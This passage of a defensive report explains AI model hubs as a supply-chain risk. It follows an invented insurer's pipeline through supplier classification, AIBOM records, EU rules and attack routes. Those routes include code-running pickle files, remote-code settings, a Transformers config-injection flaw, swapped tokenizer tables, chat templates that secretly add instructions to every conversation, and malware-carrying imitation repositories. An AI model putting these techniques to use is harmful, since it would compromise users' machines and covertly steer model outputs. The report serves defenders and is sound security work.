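# Third-party AI model hubs and external hosting as a supply-chain risk: classifying them, monitoring them and keeping secrets out of their reach

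## What model hubs, notebooks and orchestration tools bring into an organisation

A model hub is a public website where anyone can publish or download machine-learning models. The largest is Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets and small demonstration applications. Hubs exist because training a model from scratch is expensive. According to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), most engineers take a model that someone else has trained and either use it as it is or adapt it. The organisation then adds other third-party software and services, including packages to read the model files, rented services for experiments, and tools to run the steps in order. Security specialists call these outside suppliers a supply chain, and an attack that reaches a victim through something the victim chose to install is a supply-chain attack.

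The company that runs a model hub stores the files, but the publisher, meaning the account that uploads a model, decides what is in them. A model's address begins with the publisher's name, so `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017` comes from the account of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Often the publisher is not the company that trained the model. In late October 2026, the list of trending models on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 1.38 million downloads for a compressed version of that model from another account, ISTA-DASLab, compared with 117,000 for DeepSeek's own repository. A hub's owner can also change. Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face is due to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

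### How large the largest hub is

The same Hugging Face page listed 3,192,960 models. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists more than 1 million datasets and 2 million demonstration applications, called Spaces. The company's autumn report puts the number of Spaces at 1.5 million, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The lower figure is probably more accurate, because the summer report gave 1.44 million at the end of July, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users of the site in 2025.

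For a defender, the rate of growth matters more than the total. Users added about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网, or about 6,600 a day. In September, roughly one in seven new repositories came from client software that identified itself as an AI agent. Nobody can review that many repositories by hand, so any check that covers every upload has to be automatic.

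A small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. 华尔街见闻 reports from the summer figures that, by the end of July, 1.5% of model repositories, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. An organisation that keeps to well-known models therefore has a fairly short list to keep track of. It still has to pick the right repository, which is hard when one family, Alibaba's Qwen, has more than 170,000 derivatives on the site.

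### What a repository contains

Each model on the hub is stored in a repository, a folder tracked by the version-control system Git. Git keeps the history of the files and gives each saved state, called a commit, its own identifier. Most of the folder's size comes from the weights, the numbers produced by training. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 54 gigabytes. A configuration file describes the model's architecture, including the number of layers and their sizes. The tokenizer files hold the rules for splitting text into pieces and converting them to the numbers a language model works on. Most repositories also have a model card, in which the publisher describes the model's purpose, limits and test results. Some contain Python code, usually because the architecture is too new or unusual for the standard libraries to include it.

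All of these are artifacts, a word that covers any file or bundle a pipeline takes in or puts out. Datasets, software packages and container images are artifacts too. (A container image is a program bundled with everything it needs to run.)

Weights come in several file formats, and a repository may hold the same weights in more than one. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Those instructions may call almost any function, so reading a pickle file can execute code that a stranger placed in it. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only numbers and descriptive data, so reading it should not execute anything. GGUF, a third common format, dates from 2023 and is optimised for loading large language models quickly.

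### What one line of code sets in motion

The code that reads a model or dataset file and turns it into objects in memory is the loader. With Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for using models, an engineer who wants a model for sorting text can write a single line:

`AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("some-publisher/some-model")`

In a typical setup, that line does the following.

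1. The library looks for a hub access token in the computer's settings or the user's home folder and, if it finds one, sends it with its requests. It asks the hub for the current state of the repository. As the line names no version, it gets the newest commit on the main branch, whatever that is today.
2. It downloads the configuration file and reads the model's architecture from it.
3. It picks the Python code for that architecture. Usually the code is already part of Transformers. If the configuration points to Python files in the repository instead, the library can download and run those, provided that the caller has switched this on.
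4. It looks for a weights file, with safetensors as its first choice and pickle as the fallback, and saves a copy on disk for next time.
5. It builds an empty model in memory and fills in the numbers.

A second, similar line fetches the tokenizer. The engineer sees a progress bar and then a working model.

This whole sequence runs in an ordinary Python process with the rights of whoever started it. If that process can open the customer database, so can any code that arrives with the model. The code can also read every password in the process's environment variables (the named settings that an operating system passes to a program).

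Transformers does not cover every model. Kellas and colleagues explain that a model's documentation specifies the library for loading it, which may be a specialised one such as ultralytics for images or flair for text. Each library has its own loader and its own dependencies, the other packages it needs to work. Trying one model can therefore bring in a dozen pieces of software that nobody in the organisation chose individually. Datasets arrive similarly, through a library that fetches and unpacks them with a line or two of code.

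### The tools around the model

A notebook is a document that combines text, code and results, and users run its code one block at a time. Jupyter is the usual software, and services such as Google Colab offer notebooks that run on the provider's machines. For example, an analyst might open a tutorial notebook from a model's publisher and run its first block, which installs several packages. The publisher's code then runs in the analyst's session and can reach any data and passwords that the session can.

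Orchestration tools schedule the steps of a pipeline or an AI agent, or connect them to models and data. Airflow, for instance, can start a training job every night once new data has arrived. The tool needs access to each system it connects. A gateway is an orchestration component that passes requests to several model providers, so that an application can switch between, say, OpenAI and Anthropic without a rewrite. The gateway holds the keys for all of these providers. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway. Attackers compromised its package in March 2026, potentially exposing 500,000 credentials, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026).

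CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) systems, such as GitHub Actions, run automated jobs that test, build and release software whenever it changes. Each job runs on a machine or container called a runner. Some organisations use a fresh runner for every job, while others reuse the same one for months, so anything one job leaves behind is still there for the next.

Jobs need secrets, which are credentials such as passwords, access tokens and signing keys. Typically, someone created the secret years ago, pasted it into the CI/CD settings and has not changed it since, and anyone who copies it can use it. A service can instead issue a short-lived credential to a particular job after verifying the job's identity. This credential expires within minutes or hours, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it.

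Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents that change if even one byte does. Git's commit identifiers are hashes, so an engineer can pin a hub model by adding a commit identifier to the line of code above. Without a pin, a job installs the newest version available when it runs. In spring 2026, a version of PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, carried code that stole credentials. The compromise lasted 42 minutes, according to The Next Web. A job that installed the latest release during that time got the malicious version, while a job pinned to an earlier release did not. Pinning also keeps a bad version in place if that is the one pinned, and it needs a fixed version to refer to. Hugging Face's Storage Buckets, which are meant for training checkpoints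 and logs, keep no version history, so there is no commit to pin and the user has to record a hash of each file.

An organisation can keep track of what it has taken in with an internal registry and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The registry stores the model versions the organisation has checked and approved, so its pipelines can load them without going back to the hub. An AIBOM is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. Security teams can use it to check within minutes whether a compromised package is in use anywhere.

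The last item is egress, the network traffic that leaves a job or an organisation. A remote attacker cannot use a stolen secret until they receive it, so the connections a job is allowed to open matter as much as the files it is allowed to read.

### An insurer that sorts letters

An invented insurer serves as the example throughout. It receives thousands of letters a week, including claims, complaints, cancellations and changes of address, and wants software to send each one to the right department. Its engineers choose an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on letters that staff have already sorted. The job does not need a large model, since one with fewer than a billion parameters can learn to tell a complaint from a claim. Models of that size account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face among models of known size, according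 to 华尔街见闻.

The work runs as six automated stages.

| Stage | What the job does | What it takes in from outside | Secrets it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Downloads the model and copies it to the insurer's storage | The hub repository | Hub read token |
| Scan | Inspects the files for malware and embedded code | The repository's files, the scanner | None |
| Fine-tune | Loads the model and trains it on sorted letters | The model, training packages | Training-data credential, experiment-tracker key |
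| Evaluate | Tests the result on letters kept out of training | The fine-tuned model, testing packages | Training-data credential, experiment-tracker key |
| Package | Builds a container image and signs it | A base image, serving software | Image-registry credential, signing identity |
| Deploy | Installs the image where it will sort live post | The finished image, deployment software | Deployment credential |

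The six secrets differ in what a thief could do with them. The hub read token would let an outsider download whatever the insurer keeps in private repositories on the hub. The training-data credential opens the archive of letters, which contain customers' illnesses, debts and bank details, and its loss would be a reportable data breach in many countries. The experiment-tracker key is for an online service that records the settings and results of each training run. Those records become sensitive if an engineer logs a few sample letters to see where the model goes wrong.

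The other three affect what the insurer runs. The image-registry credential lets its holder upload container images to the registry that the servers pull from. The signing identity produces the digital signature that those servers use to recognise the insurer's own images, so a thief with both the registry credential and the signing identity can pass off another image as the insurer's. The deployment credential lets its holder change what is running in production.

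The table shows what each stage needs, but few teams build their first version that way. The insurer's engineers start with one CI/CD project and one long-lived runner. They store all six secrets in the project's settings, and the system passes all six to every job as environment variables. The pipeline works on the first afternoon, but the job that unpacks a model from an unknown publisher also receives the production credential, which it doesn't need.

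Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed datasets, and that the attacker then used this access to collect cloud and cluster credentials. The insurer is smaller and its pipeline is simpler, but it also feeds outside files to machines that can reach its keys. It therefore needs to identify where, in each of its six stages, someone else's code or data comes within reach of these secrets.

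## Classifying hubs and tools as third-party components

Most organisations of the insurer's size keep a supplier inventory, which lists the outside companies they depend on and records an internal owner, a contract and a risk rating for each. The insurer's inventory has one line for its new model: "Hugging Face, AI models, free of charge". Hugging Face only stores the files. The entry omits the account that uploaded the model, the exact files the insurer uses and the software that opens them, any of which can cause harm even when the hub works properly.

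### Four entries in place of one

The hub operator controls the accounts, storage and download servers, so a breach there can affect every repository on the site. The publisher controls one account and can replace or abandon its files at any time. The artifact is the repository at one commit, which stays the same as long as the insurer pins it. The loader's developers may have no connection with the publisher, and a flaw in the loader can affect models from every source.

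Hugging Face runs the hub and also develops Transformers, the insurer's loader. The hub and the loader still need separate entries because the insurer could replace either one and keep the other.

The publisher of a model may not be the developer who trained it, and ordinary software inventories have the same problem. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The 2021 US template for one had a "Supplier Name" field, which proved ambiguous wherever a distributor was involved. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, replaced that field with "Component Producer", the organisation that created the component. If the producer is unclear, the entry should state that the provenance is unknown. For a hub model, it makes sense to record both the developer and the uploading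 account.

The insurer's single line then becomes the following, with an invented publisher and model.

| Entry | What the insurer records | Who could answer a question | What the insurer can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub operator | Hugging Face, free account, one read token | The support desk | Standard terms and public incident notices |
| Publisher | Account `example-lab`, and the original developer if different | Whoever reads the repository's discussion page | A model card, a licence, the history of changes and perhaps a reply |
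| Artifact | `example-lab/short-text-base` at one commit, with a hash of each file | Nobody | The results of its own tests and scans |
| Loader | Transformers and safetensors, each at an exact version | The project's maintainers | Source code, release notes and security advisories |

The usual way to assess a supplier is to send it a questionnaire and write the answers into a contract, but that rarely works for a free download. The publisher, whether a large company or a student, has promised the insurer nothing, and common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 expressly disclaim any warranty. The insurer therefore has to do the work it would normally ask of a supplier, which means using a fixed version, testing it, keeping a copy and being ready to stop using it.

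With a paid plan, the insurer can ask the operator for contract terms such as a deadline for reporting breaches. The contract doesn't bind the publisher, who isn't a party to it.

### The joint guidance from eight countries

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on this supply chain in October 2025 and reissued it on 5 March 2026 with seven agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is for organisations that develop or buy AI systems. According to the change list in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the agencies kept most of the structure and added sections on assessing the supply chain, revising risk management, quarantining outside data and testing a model's performance.

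The agencies sort components into five categories and list "key questions" for each that an organisation can ask a vendor or its own staff.

| Category | Key questions, shortened | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI data | Where does the training data come from, and is it accurate and unbiased? Has anyone tampered with it? How would we limit the damage if it leaked? | Test outside data on isolated systems before using it; record its origin |
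| Machine-learning models | Is the saved file compromised? Has anyone maliciously altered the model? Is it hiding malware? Can it cope with unusual inputs? | Safe file formats, performance tests, a registry of approved versions |
| AI software | Do the libraries and their dependencies add vulnerabilities? | Malware scans, an SBOM, minimum permissions |
| Infrastructure and hardware | How do we limit what an attacker can reach? | Signed drivers and firmware, separate management networks |
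| Third-party services | How do we avoid harm from a provider's poor security? | Vendor assessments, contract terms, continued monitoring |

These categories are based on the type of component, so a hub falls into several. The operator is a third-party service, the artifact is a model and the loader is AI software. The publisher has no category and is covered only by the advice to take models from "trusted and reputable providers where possible", where a reader could think "provider" means Hugging Face rather than the publisher. The agencies don't explain how to establish that a provider is reputable, but they add that this advice "does not eliminate all risk" and that organisations should treat all content from the web as untrusted.

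For a free model, many of the questions have only partial answers. The insurer can explain where its own sorted letters came from and who has had access to them. It can't do the same for the text on which `example-lab` trained the original model, unless the model card covers it. If the card doesn't, the insurer should record "unknown" and decide whether it can accept that gap. It probably can for a tool that sorts letters into piles, but the gap would be harder to accept in a model that decided claims.

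Two of the recommendations are about record-keeping. Organisations should "require and maintain" an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documentation. They should also keep a registry of the specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and put every new version through the same process before use. The insurer can require an AIBOM only from a supplier who wants its business. With a free model, it can prefer publishers who provide one, as the agencies suggest, but will usually have to write its own. The insurer can start the registry at once because it doesn't need outside cooperation.

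The agencies' list of contract terms includes audit rights, continuity requirements, a written division of responsibilities and limits on using the customer's data for training. These terms suit a notebook service or a commercial gateway.

The agencies tell each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment and to consult more detailed technical guidance on implementation. They provide no scoring method and name no AIBOM format. They recommend security tools for models but warn that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify". They also note that hashes and digital signatures can confirm that a file matches what the source published but can't reveal anything done to it before publication.

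### Which rules reach a free hub

The joint guidance is advice, and so are the main American publications. Special Publication 800-161, from the US standards institute NIST, covers how buyers should assess suppliers, set requirements for them and monitor them. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is mainly for software producers. Its recommendations include verifying outside components and recording where they came from. Neither publication binds a private company unless a contract or another rule adopts it. The insurer can follow both in its own work, but a publisher on a free hub has no reason to comply with either.

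MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, and it creates no duties. The joint guidance in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* links to the ATLAS entry AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise. An organisation can label entries in its inventory with that code, so that staff who later read an incident report with the same code can find the suppliers it might concern.

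European law is stricter. If the insurer is German, it must comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, which has applied since January 2025. Insurers must keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. At least once a year, they must also report the number of new agreements, the categories of provider and the services involved, according to Article 28(3), as quoted in a question on the European Banking Authority (EBA) website.

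Whether a free hub belongs in that register depends on what counts as an ICT service. The definition covers digital and data services provided through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis", according to Mondaq's *European Commission Clarifies Definition of "ICT Services" Under DORA*. It is intentionally broad, and each financial firm has to judge which of its services fall under it. A paid hub subscription fits easily. A free account from which a pipeline fetches models every night arguably fits too, since the definition doesn't mention price. A single download that the insurer keeps in its own storage is closer to a one-off purchase. Such purchases may fall outside the register, according to Copla's *14 regulator comments on DORA RoI* (2026), though that is a software vendor's summary of regulators' comments.

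DORA's contract rules are even harder to apply, because they assume the firm has a provider to negotiate with. In December 2024 a financial firm asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) whether lighter duties could apply to products under non-negotiated licences, such as open-source software. ESMA lists the question without an answer.

One DORA duty can cover free software because it doesn't depend on a contract. Article 10 of DORA's technical standard on risk management, as quoted in a submission in the Bundestag lobby register, requires financial firms to track the third-party libraries, including open-source ones, used by any ICT service that supports a critical or important function. If the insurer treats claims handling as such a function, it must track the Transformers library. BaFin, the German financial regulator, issued guidance in December 2025 on applying DORA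 to AI. The guidance is aimed particularly at banks and at insurers under the EU's Solvency II regime, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*. According to Mondaq's summary, BaFin asks for particular attention to open-source components, which may bring in hidden dependencies or vulnerabilities.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's security law for hardware and software products, is only partly in effect. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements follow on 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's account of the European Commission's July guidance. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must now send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's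 *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

A free hub is largely outside the CRA because, under recital 20, hosting products on an open repository does not by itself count as making them available on the market. A publisher who gives away open-source software without monetising it is also largely outside the CRA. A company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services might be covered, since under recital 15 an intention to monetise other services is a sign of commercial supply. It is less clear whether model weights are software. In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission described computer code as either machine code or source code. Weights are a file of numbers and are hard to place in either category, though any Python files in the repository are plainly source code.

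Most of the burden falls on the company that builds the free component into a product. The insurer runs its letter sorter in-house and doesn't sell it, so it is not a manufacturer under the Act. It would become one if it sold the software to smaller insurers to install. If it offered the sorter only as an online service, the Act would usually not apply, since customers would have nothing to install. According to *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, a business that puts an AI model into a product and markets it under its own name is the manufacturer, whether the model is open source or commercial, and is liable for third-party components as it is for its own software. Orrick explains more precisely that the manufacturer need not make each open-source component comply, but must exercise due diligence over them and ensure that the product as a whole complies.

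The CRA may also make loaders easier to assess. It creates a category called open-source "stewards" for organisations that sustain the development of free software intended for commercial use. According to the European Commission, a steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report actively exploited vulnerabilities, though it faces no fines. If the organisation behind a loader is a steward, the insurer can ask for that policy.

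### An AIBOM entry for the letter sorter

An ordinary SBOM is not enough for a machine-learning system. CISA's minimum elements require an SBOM to cover all of a program's components but allow it to leave out files that contain no code. A complete SBOM for the letter sorter could therefore list dozens of Python packages and omit the model's weights.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) filled this gap in May with a list of minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", its term for an AIBOM. The elements, which are not mandatory, form seven clusters: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The group warns that such a list does little for security on its own, and that organisations have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

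The two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI systems. CycloneDX has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5 in June 2023, and SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets, according to Garberding (2026). The table uses CycloneDX. The insurer needs two linked entries, one for the model it downloaded and one for the model it made from that download. All the values are invented, and a real entry would give commits and hashes in full.

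| What it records | CycloneDX field | Downloaded model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `name` | short-text-base | letter-sorter |
| Version | `version` | Commit `3b7e41c` | 1.3.0 |
| Developer | `manufacturer` | Example Lab | The insurer |
| Publisher | `publisher` | Hub account `example-lab` | The insurer |
| Distributor | `supplier` | Hugging Face | The insurer |
| Identifier for automated look-up | `purl` | `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/short-text-base@3b7e41c` | None; the insurer uses its registry number |
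| Hash | `hashes` | SHA-256 of the weights file | SHA-256 of the weights file |
| Licence | `licenses` | Apache 2.0 | Internal use only |
| Parent model | `pedigree` | Unknown | short-text-base, commit `3b7e41c` |
| Design and task | `modelCard` | Transformer, 140 million weights, represents short texts as numbers | Same design, sorts letters among 12 departments |
| Training data | `modelCard` | Web text, sources unknown | 60,000 sorted letters, with health and bank details |
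| Known limits | `modelCard` | German and English only | Poor on scanned handwriting |
| Software it needs | `dependencies` | Transformers, safetensors and PyTorch at exact versions | The same, plus the serving software |

Writing "unknown" for a model's training sources shows later readers that someone looked for them and didn't find them. Under CISA's rules, SBOM authors must state whether a missing value is unknown or deliberately withheld, because an empty field could mean either.

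CISA and the G7 differ over the developer field. CISA wants exactly one producer for each component, while the G7 allows several, including companies that only fine-tuned the model. Two entries, each with a single developer and connected by the parent-model field, satisfy both.

The separate fields let the insurer search for affected systems when something goes wrong. If researchers announce a flaw in Transformers, the insurer searches `dependencies` and finds the letter sorter. If someone takes over the `example-lab` account, a search of `publisher` finds the downloaded model, and the parent-model field leads from there to the version in production. If the hub is breached, the insurer searches `supplier`. With the old one-line record, staff would have had to open every project to check.

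The internal registry should record who approved the model, when and after which tests, alongside the approved copy of the files, because an AIBOM entry doesn't cover these details.

### Scoring suppliers

The insurer can't examine every supplier equally closely, so it needs to rank them. A simple way is to score each from 1 to 3 on three criteria.

*Code execution* measures whether the supplier brings outside code into jobs or sessions that the insurer's staff run. A supplier scores 1 if it never does, 2 if it could do so only after someone changed a setting, and 3 if it does so in ordinary use.

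*Secrets and data* measures what the supplier, or code that arrives through it, can reach. The score is 1 if they can reach nothing confidential, 2 if they can reach a credential or dataset of limited value, and 3 if they can reach customers' letters or a credential that opens other important systems.

The *Replacement* score is 1 if it would take days to manage without the supplier, 2 if it would take weeks and 3 if it would take months. A financial firm may already have this information, because DORA's register includes a field for how easily the firm could replace each provider, according to *ICT Third-Party Provider Register*, an unofficial guide from DORA Penetration Testing.

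The insurer uses the hub for its letter sorter. It has set Transformers to load only safetensors files and reject Python code from the repository, and the job that fetches the model holds only the hub read token. Its analysts use a rented notebook service for experiments with anonymised letters. Its customer-service team drafts replies with commercial models through a gateway that runs on the vendor's machines. The gateway holds the keys for three model providers and passes on the text of the letters. If it disappeared, the team could switch to calling those providers directly within a few days. The scores below are illustrative, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

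| Supplier | Code execution | Secrets and data | Replacement | Sum (of 9) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Notebook service | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Hosted gateway | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The gateway ranks last by total points. If the insurer gave a full review to every supplier with 6 points or more, it would review the hub and the notebook service but approve the gateway without one, even though the gateway holds the provider keys and has access to real letters.

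This happens because adding the scores lets a low one offset a high one. A thief who has the insurer's keys is just as dangerous when the gateway is easy to replace, so these scores shouldn't offset each other the way scores for price and quality might. A supplier with one 3 and two 1s totals 5, while one with three 2s totals 6, so the sum can rank a supplier with a severe problem below one with only moderate problems. Using each supplier's highest score instead puts the gateway and the notebook service in the top tier and the hub in the second.

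Classifying suppliers by their highest score also has a drawback. Three criteria with three possible scores allow 27 combinations, and 19 of them contain at least one 3, so an organisation that gives high scores freely will soon have most of its suppliers in the top tier. It can use the sum of the scores to decide which suppliers in that tier to review first, since all of them will be reviewed whatever their total. It should also check which criterion produced the 3, because a high score for secrets calls for narrower access and a high score for replacement calls for a spare copy or a second supplier.

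The scores depend more on how the insurer uses a supplier than on the supplier itself. In the first version of the insurer's pipeline, every job received all six secrets and the loader would fall back on pickle files, so the hub, Hugging Face, would have scored 3 for both code execution and secrets. The insurer brought both scores down to 2 by changing only its own settings. Replacing the customer-service team's hosted gateway with LiteLLM on the insurer's own servers would raise the gateway's score for code execution from 1 to 3, because outside code would run on those servers in ordinary use. The insurer therefore needs to rescore a supplier whenever it changes how it uses that supplier, as well as at the annual review.

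## How a downloaded model can run code or change hands

The insurer has set Transformers to load only safetensors files and to reject Python code from the repository. These settings block the two best-known ways for a downloaded model to run a stranger's code. An attacker has at least five other ways to harm the insurer through a model, and some need no malicious code.

### A pickle file that runs code when it loads

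A user only has to load a malicious model file to fall victim to it. One of the attacker's instructions can start another program while the rest rebuild a working model, so the user gets the expected result and has no reason to look further. Hugging Face warns users about this in its documentation.

The attack works only if the loader runs the file's instructions without restriction. PyTorch, the library that most Transformers models run on, has a restricted mode called `weights_only`, which permits only the functions needed to rebuild weights. It became the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. Older versions, and programs that switch the mode off, still let the file call almost any function.

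Other loaders may have no such mode. JFrog (2025), which sells a model scanner, lists Joblib and Dill among the pickle-based formats. Joblib is a common way to save small statistical models, so an insurer may have used it for years without thinking of those models as AI.

A model file can load harmful code from another model. JFrog describes a model, `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, whose file contained an instruction to download and load a second model that carried the malicious code. Hugging Face's scan results showed the first model as safe.

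Some formats that don't use pickle can also run code. A TensorFlow model can include a Lambda layer, a step that the model's author writes in Python. Depending on the model, that code runs when the model loads or later, when it makes a prediction.

### Repository code that the user has allowed

The Transformers library runs Python files from a model's repository only if the caller adds `trust_remote_code=True` to the line that loads the model. People often add it because they copied the line from the model card or because loading failed without it. An attacker who controls those files can then run code on the machine that loads the model, without exploiting a software flaw.

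Few models need this permission. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories and found custom loading code in 36,697 of them, or 1.74%. The study counted a repository if it had the hub's tag for custom code or contained a Python file with one of the names that model-loading libraries look for. Almost two-thirds of the models with custom code generate text. The insurer can easily find a small text sorter without custom code, but a team that wants a new language model in the week of its release may have to allow it.

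Developers often misunderstand the setting. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about it and its equivalent in PyTorch Hub, another model collection. Many users thought the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning and believed that choosing a version also granted the permission, or that granting the permission also fixed the version.

The permission covers whatever Python files the job downloads on the day it runs, including any that a thief has added after taking over the account. Pinning the model is not always enough, because its configuration can point to Python files in a different repository. Transformers has a separate argument, `code_revision`, for pinning those files.

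*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 open-source projects, all of which used models that a security scanner had flagged. It found that none of the recurring ways programmers used these models included checking the model's origin. Some programmers set `trust_remote_code=True` in the same call that named the flagged model.

### A configuration file that the library trusts too far

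In February 2026 the security firm Pluto Security reported that one setting in a model's configuration file, a harmless-looking list in plain text, could make Transformers download and run a stranger's code, even with `trust_remote_code` switched off. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2026-4372.

According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, several design decisions combined to cause the vulnerability. When Transformers read a configuration file, it copied every field into its own settings, including internal ones that publishers were not supposed to set. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates each piece of a text to the others. If the field named a repository on the hub, Transformers treated the repository as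 a source of faster attention code, downloaded the Python package there and ran it without prompting the user.

The attacker controlled one repository containing a model with an extra line in its configuration and another containing a package with the malicious code. The user only had to load the model in the normal way for the code to run, even if the weights were clean safetensors files.

Users were exposed only if they had Transformers between versions 4.56.0 and 5.2.x and an optional package called `kernels`, which comes with the `transformers[all]` installation option and is common on machines with graphics processors. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives a wider range, all versions before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's narrower range is probably the right one for searching old job logs, because the vulnerable code first appeared in 4.56.0.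 The difference doesn't matter for upgrading, because version 5.3.0 contains the fix.

That version ignores the dangerous internal fields in a downloaded configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for attention code from anywhere except Hugging Face's official `kernels-community` account. Staff can search saved configuration files for `_attn_implementation_internal`, which should not appear in a file from the hub.

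Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the first report. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine fixes, and the public CVE entry appeared on 24 May. A team that waits for a CVE entry before upgrading would have stayed exposed for another 81 days. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack on its own test machine and describes no real victims.

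If the insurer had run an affected version with `kernels` installed, its two settings would not have protected it. Its supplier table gave the hub a 2 for code execution, assuming that outside code could run only after someone changed a setting. In that case the correct score would have been 3, but nobody at the insurer could have known that.

In April 2025 researchers disclosed a comparable flaw in PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434, which let a specially made model file run code even in the restricted `weights_only` mode. Pluto Security concludes that organisations should treat loading a model as running code, whatever the settings, and keep production credentials out of the process that loads it. Two such flaws within a year, in two of the most widely used libraries, are good grounds for that advice.

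### An altered tokenizer or chat template

Suppose the table in the tokenizer files gives "cancel" the number 4071 and "claim" the number 912. If an attacker swaps the two numbers, the model receives "claim" when a customer writes "cancel", even though the weights are unchanged. A model that writes text also uses this table to turn its output back into words, so an attacker could change a name or part of a web address in every answer.

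The user does nothing unusual here, since every text model needs a tokenizer. The attacker must control the tokenizer files, perhaps through a stolen account or a repackaged copy of a popular model, and get the altered files into the job that uses the model. If the letter sorter's table is altered before fine-tuning, the training partly corrects for it, because the model learns from letters encoded in the same wrong way. A change after evaluation is worse, because the model has already passed its tests. This could happen if the insurer pinned the version in the line of code that loads the model but forgot to do so in the line that loads the tokenizer.

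A chat model reads the whole conversation as one long text. Its chat template determines how the software assembles that text, including the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language that supports conditions, so an attacker can write a template that adds an instruction to every conversation, or only to those that mention a certain product. The user never sees the instruction, because the software adds it after they press "send".

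The attack works only if the application uses the template from the repository, as most do by default. The letter sorter doesn't need a template, but the insurer would have to consider the attack if its customer-service team replaced the commercial models it uses through the gateway with a downloaded chat model.

These files normally change only what the model reads or writes. Transformers processes templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps them away from the rest of the computer. Until May 2024, the llama-cpp-python library processed templates inside GGUF files without a sandbox, so a template could run code on the user's machine (CVE-2024-34359). A tokenizer can also come as Python code, which `trust_remote_code` governs like any other repository code.

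### An imitation repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). An insurer might want such a tool for anonymising letters. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a copy from an account called Open-OSS at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The copy's model card matched OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

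According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the instructions differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to servers. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without an error message.

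Here the attacker controlled the account, the files and the instructions, but the user still had to mistake Open-OSS for OpenAI and run the script. The insurer's settings for Transformers would not have protected an engineer who ran it, because the script ran outside Transformers. Recording a hash of each file would not have helped much either, because the malware came from other sites and the attacker could change it without altering the repository.

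The attacker had probably used this method before. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, `anthfu`, all uploaded on 24 April. Their names borrowed from well-known model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Such imitations can blend in with the thousands of honest derivatives, where an unfamiliar account name doesn't stand out.

### An abandoned account name

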